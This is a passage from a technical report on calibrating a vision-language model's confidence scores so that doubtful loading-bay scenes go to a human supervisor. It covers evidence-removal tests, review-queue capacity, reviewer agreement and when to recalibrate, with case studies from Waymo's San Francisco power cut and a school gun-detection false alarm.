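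Training helps most when the existing scores rank scenes badly. The rise in AUROC from VL-Calibration, for example, would make any threshold much better at separating scenes that need REVIEW from those that don't. An operator can therefore train the model to improve its scores and still let outside code decide which scenes go to REVIEW. Training changes what each score means, so the operator has to set a new threshold afterwards.

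## Keeping the label calibrated in use

A threshold that works well on the calibration set can fail a month later because a lamp breaks, a lorry blocks a camera or the provider replaces the model. A conformal guarantee doesn't cover such changes, because it assumes that new scenes resemble the calibration scenes. An operator can find some of these failures before release by deliberately removing evidence. Others appear only in use, so somebody has to keep checking the system's decisions, the review queue and the supervisor's verdicts.

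### Removing evidence before release

The operator takes clear scenes with known labels and makes copies that show less, for example by darkening them, dropping frames or hiding the object the decision depends on. The system labels both sets with the threshold switched off, which gives an error rate and an average confidence for each. The operator then switches the threshold on and records coverage and risk. If the copies cause more errors, average confidence should fall by about as many points as accuracy, and REVIEW should catch enough of the extra errors to keep risk steady.

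Ortiz ran a test of this kind in January 2026 with 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered each question from up to 18 frames and then from 6. At a threshold of 0.71, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, while risk stayed near 9%.

Confidence is supposed to match accuracy, so a change in confidence should be compared with the change in accuracy. When the number of frames fell by 67%, accuracy fell by only about 4 points, from 76.4% to 72.6%, and mean stated confidence fell by about 3 points. Ortiz compares the drop in confidence with the drop in frames instead, and concludes that the model's confidence fails to track the evidence. If confidence had also fallen by 67%, it would have been about 0.27 for answers that were right 73% of the time.

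The threshold also worked as an operator would want, since errors among the accepted answers fell from 18 to 15 even though errors among all answers rose from about 70 to about 80.

The amount of data removed is a poor measure of the evidence lost. Six frames are often enough to answer a question about a short video, as Ortiz acknowledges. Heavy image compression also discards a lot of data, but it raised the error rate by only 0.6 points. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that VLMs can remain accurate on standard benchmarks even when the whole image is severely damaged.

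Ortiz's stronger evidence comes from a test that showed the model six frames from only one half of the video, so it could not see what happened in the other half. The table gives results for stated confidence and for the probability of the top answer letter. The two measures used different prompts, so their accuracy figures aren't comparable.

| Frames shown | Accuracy, stated-confidence prompt | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy, single-letter prompt | Mean top probability |
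|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, whole video | 76.4% | 0.818 | 82.4% | 0.871 |
| 6, whole video | 72.6% | 0.786 | 81.3% | 0.876 |
| 6, first half | 74.3% | 0.792 | 77.3% | 0.861 |
| 6, second half | 74.7% | 0.800 | 78.7% | 0.872 |

With only the first half of the video, accuracy on the single-letter prompt fell by 5 points and the top probability by 1. With only the second half, accuracy fell by almost 4 points and the top probability didn't fall. The model's overconfidence on this measure grew from about 5 points to about 9. Stated confidence tracked accuracy much better, falling by about 2 to 3 points in the half-video tests while accuracy fell by about 2. So the results support a narrower conclusion than Ortiz's. The token probabilities hardly changed when evidence was missing, but stated confidence fell roughly as it should. Even the 5-point fall is only about 15 questions, so chance may account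 for some of it, and the results come from one model that is now old.

The steady 9% risk also hides differences between kinds of question. For descriptive questions, such as what or where something is, coverage stayed at 81% when the model saw fewer frames, but risk rose from 7.4% to 13.6%. Errors rose from 6 to 11, which could be chance. Questions about causes and the order of events had lower coverage and lower risk, which offset the increase.

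### Hiding the deciding object

*Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (Muhamath, 2026) removed evidence more precisely by covering the object each question was about. In 176 pictures, this cut a small VLM's accuracy from 64% to 36%. In the 170 pictures with room for a mask of the same size elsewhere, that mask reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points, so the errors came from the missing object rather than the grey rectangle. An operator can easily copy this control in the loading bay by covering the worker in one copy of a scene and an equal area of floor in another. REVIEW should rise only for the first.

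The model's confidence also fell, but not by enough. Its typical token probability fell 16 points, from about 0.73 to 0.57, while accuracy fell 28 points. Muhamath also covered the object in four steps and found that confidence rose at least once in 92% of the series. That figure overstates the problem because it counts rises of any size. Confidence rose at 44% of the individual steps, and at that rate four independent steps would include at least one rise 90% of the time. The overall fall in confidence is more useful to an operator than small changes between steps.

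*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* gives six examples in which models were more than 99% confident in a wrong answer and hiding the relevant part of the image changed almost nothing.

Hiding part of the evidence may be a harder test than hiding all of it. *LegendBench* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on questions that depend on a legend, the key to a graphic's symbols. With the whole legend hidden, the model abstained on only 18% of the questions it couldn't answer. It also rarely abstained when the needed entry was missing but others were visible. A bay test should therefore include scenes with the cloth visible and the worker hidden, and scenes with both hidden.

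### Darkness and blank images

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a much worse failure on darkened photographs. Two small VLMs had to name the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options for each. Cutting the brightness to 15% and adding noise lowered Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy from 99% to 22%, about chance. Its stated confidence fell by only 3 points and its token probabilities by 6. A threshold that accepted the bright photographs would probably have accepted most of the dark ones.

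Correcting the scores on undamaged photographs made the model's overconfidence in the dark worse. On the undamaged photographs, its confidence was about 90% but it was right 99% of the time, so temperature scaling raised its confidence and cut the expected calibration error from 0.090 to 0.002. In the dark, the same correction raised the error from 0.65 to 0.76, because confidence was already far too high. An operator who calibrates on daytime images could likewise make calibration worse at night.

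Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model runs. In the loading bay, code could measure the average brightness of each image and reject a SAFE label if the brightness is below a set level. Larger models may handle dark images better. The operator can test this by photographing the bay with the lights off.

The test should also include a blank image, such as a disconnected camera might send. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that when the mammogram was blank or absent, the confidence of MedGemma, a medical VLM, in its chosen answer rose from 57 to 95 out of 100.

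### The review queue

Suppose the site's cameras together send 1,000 scenes an hour and each review takes one minute. At a 5% review rate, one supervisor spends 50 minutes of each hour reviewing 50 scenes. At 8%, 80 scenes arrive each hour and the supervisor clears 60, so the backlog grows by 20. After an eight-hour shift, 160 scenes are waiting, and the next one will wait 2 hours and 40 minutes.

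Scenes also have to wait when the supervisor has some time to spare, because they don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and every review takes exactly one minute, the long-run average wait in minutes is

ρ / [2(1 − ρ)],

where ρ is the share of the supervisor's time that reviews take up.

| Review rate | Review work per hour | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
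| 3% | 30 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| 5% | 50 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 5.7% | 57 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 5.9% | 59 minutes | 29.5 minutes |
| 8% | 80 minutes | Keeps growing |

A small change in the threshold can therefore turn a short wait into a very long one. The operator needs spare capacity and a rule for which label to use while a case waits. At the costs used earlier, UNSAFE has the lower expected cost as a temporary label whenever the chance of danger is above 0.091, so the forklift should stop for the orange cloth until the supervisor replies.

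Images from a real camera repeat the same scene more often than randomly chosen images do. A camera that takes six images a minute will send reviewers the same strip of orange cloth 60 times in ten minutes, which is an hour of work if each review takes a minute. Code can prevent this by grouping the repeats into one review, as long as it opens a new review when the scene changes.

### The San Francisco power cut

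Confirmation requests from Waymo's driverless taxis bunched together on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that lights began failing around noon without causing its cars much trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

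Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its first account of the event, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Occasional requests are manageable when lights fail one at a time, but a power cut can prompt requests from many junctions at once. A staffing plan based on the average number of requests doesn't allow for such surges.

According to the filing, 829 cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total doesn't reflect the queue alone. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. But the SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. (It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing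 stops with cars.) KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller to the emergency phone line spent 53 minutes on hold.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo told the city it had also created a triage system.

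Marking a blackout is a good remedy if it resolves the cars' uncertainty. Lowering a threshold just to clear a backlog would be dangerous, because the system would accept more doubtful scenes at the worst moment. The loading bay could use the same alert. If it averages 50 reviews an hour, 20 in ten minutes would be very unlikely by chance, and the most likely explanation would be a shared cause such as a failed lamp.

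The power cut illustrates how review queues fail. It isn't a test of a VLM or of its calibration.

### Making the reviewer's verdict count

In October 2025, a gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County flagged a student's bag of crisps as a gun. According to the school system's timeline in the Baltimore Banner, the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and trained reviewers cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal, who also received alerts, reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23, drew their guns and handcuffed the student. The principal hadn't realised at first that the reviewers had cancelled the alert, according to ABC7's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025).

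The review worked, but the alert could still set off a police response without it. The school system chose to remind staff of the procedure at their annual training. It would be more reliable to build the procedure into the software, so that only the reviewer's verdict can trigger a response and a cancellation removes the alert from everyone's screen. In the loading bay, the supervisor's verdict should control the signal to the forklift, and anyone else who gets the image should see the verdict with it.

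A verdict that controls what happens next can also cause harm when it is wrong. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes such an error in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, though there was no crash. The cost rule earlier in the report accounts for reviewer errors only if the operator has measured them.

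Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the car may reject a remote worker's advice. A loading bay system could similarly override a supervisor's SAFE if a new image shows a person in the forklift's path, but it should never override an UNSAFE.

### Checking scenes the system decided

Reviews provide no information about scenes that never reached the supervisor. A wrong UNSAFE is usually noticed because work stops and somebody asks why, but a wrong SAFE may go unnoticed until someone gets hurt. To find these errors, the operator has to check a random sample of the scenes the system decided without review.

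If 300 random checks find no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. With one error the limit rises to about 1.6%, and with three to about 2.6%. As with the test set, someone has to find out what was in the bay for each check. At a minute each, 300 checks take five hours. The supervisor who spends 50 minutes of every hour on reviews would need 30 hours to fit them in, so the checks belong in the staffing plan.

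The supervisor's verdicts cover only the scenes that went to REVIEW, so they aren't enough to recalibrate the model, although using them alone would take less work. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) identifies this problem in an automatic system that chose a new threshold from its most recent labels, which contained too many hard cases. The random checks supply the missing easy cases. When combining the two sources, the operator has to weight each by its share of the site's scenes. If 5% of scenes go to REVIEW, the verdicts together should count for 5% of the total weight, however many of them there are.

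*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a similar routine at a company that uses a language model to judge written recommendations. People check about 300 items each week, spread across the judge's possible decisions and weighted towards new products, where problems are most likely to appear first. The mix stays the same so that results are comparable from week to week. For the bay, the equivalent of a new product could be a recently installed camera or an unfamiliar kind of vehicle.

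Frequent checks also produce false alarms. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) simulated a monitor that tests all the data collected so far, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each look. Over ten looks, the chance of at least one false alarm rose to 21%. Lowering the chance at each look to 0.5% reduced the total to 3%. Testing ten separate weekly samples at 5% each would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, because the samples don't overlap.

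### Review rates by site and condition

The review rate is available immediately and needs no labels, but the overall rate can stay the same while the rates under particular conditions change. Suppose a fifth of the scenes come from the night shift and the review rate is 5% both day and night. If it falls to 4% by day and rises to 9% at night, the overall rate is still 5%. The operator should therefore track the review rate separately by camera, time of day, weather and kind of vehicle.

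Ortiz recommends monitoring the input directly, because the review rate changes too little to be a good guide to missing evidence. That reason seems too pessimistic for a busy site. In the video test, the share of questions that fell below the threshold rose from 36% to 46%, and at 1,000 scenes an hour a change of that size would be obvious within an hour or two. Ferdous's dark photographs support the warning better, because confidence barely moved while accuracy fell sharply. Monitoring the input is sensible in both cases. For a single camera, that could mean tracking brightness, sharpness, the number of frames received and whether the view has shifted.

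Intervention rates are difficult to compare across organisations. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven companies that run self-driving vehicles about their remote staff, including how often they step in, but none disclosed that figure, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Such figures would also need context, because a low rate may mean that a robot is capable or that its threshold is lax. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of research on robots, warns that intervention rates depend heavily on calibration and the choice of threshold, and recommends reporting the detector and calibration sets beside them.

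*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trained an alert policy on past data to predict when an operator's help would be useful, given the surroundings and the robot's ability. In simulations and a study with people and a physical robot, this policy improved exploration and reduced the operators' workload compared with a fixed threshold. Exploration is very different from labelling loading-bay images, but the comparison supports measuring what each request achieves as well as counting requests.

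### Checking the reviewers

Two supervisors can label the same sample of REVIEW scenes without seeing each other's answers. Their raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common. If each calls 95% of scenes safe at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time without looking at anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

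With 96% observed agreement, kappa is only 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even high agreement doesn't prove that the supervisors are right, because they may all miss the same things.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. It can make REVIEW look successful because supervisors who defer to the model rarely disagree with it. The operator can test for it by hiding the model's label and confidence in a random half of the reviews. If supervisors miss more dangers when they see a SAFE label than when it is hidden, the label is influencing them.

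The operator needs about 200 dangerous scenes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20%. Few sites will have that many, so most will have to add staged scenes to the queue. If the test finds a bias, the simplest fix is to ask the supervisor for a verdict before showing the model's.

The Austin error doesn't look like automation bias, since the car's question suggested a school bus with active signals and the worker answered no. So an operator has to record ordinary mistakes as well as automation bias, along with the image, the question, the time taken and what was actually there.

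### When to recalibrate

The operator should treat a new model or prompt as a new system, even if its accuracy is higher, because the same score may now mean something different. In a test with text models, *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) replaced one model with a smaller one. The miss rate stayed at 8.9% with a threshold fitted to the replacement, but rose to 15.4% with the old model's threshold.

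Before switching versions, the operator can run both on a fixed set of scenes. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of cases in which the two versions choose different outcomes. If 30 scenes out of 1,000 move from SAFE to REVIEW and another 30 move from REVIEW to SAFE, the review rate stays the same but this share is 6%. Someone has to inspect those 60 scenes to judge whether the change is an improvement, starting with the 30 that no longer reach the supervisor.

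A small part of the same set is worth running every day, because a provider may change a model without notice. A sudden change in the scores on identical images would be a reason to stop and investigate.

| What changed | What the operator should repeat |
|---|---|
| Model, prompt or reply format | Comparison on the fixed set, evidence-removal test, score correction and threshold |
| Camera or lighting | Evidence-removal test, score correction and threshold, using new scenes from that camera |
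| Site rule | Labels of the affected scenes, then everything in the first row, because the prompt contains the rule |
| Cost of an error or a review | Threshold |
| Number of supervisors | Queue calculation and threshold, using logged scores |
| Review rate, for no known reason | Random checks of decided scenes and a search for the cause |

Any new threshold also needs a test on scenes not used to choose it. *X-LocVul* (2026), a study of software that detects security flaws, recommends recording each threshold with its calibration data, the expected share of positive cases, the permitted number of false alarms, and the date and conditions of the test. For the loading bay, the record should also name the exact model version and prompt. Keeping the previous version ready to run lets the operator go back to it if the new one fails.

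Recalibration can't always restore the promised error rate. In the tests in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, choosing a new threshold for each period kept the promised error rate more often than retraining did, though it required more reviews. But after one severe change in the data, even the best method missed that rate in 37% of the periods. The paper concludes that after a change that severe, a person should decide whether to keep using the model. For a loading bay, that could mean sending every scene to a supervisor, or stopping the forklifts if there are too many scenes to review.
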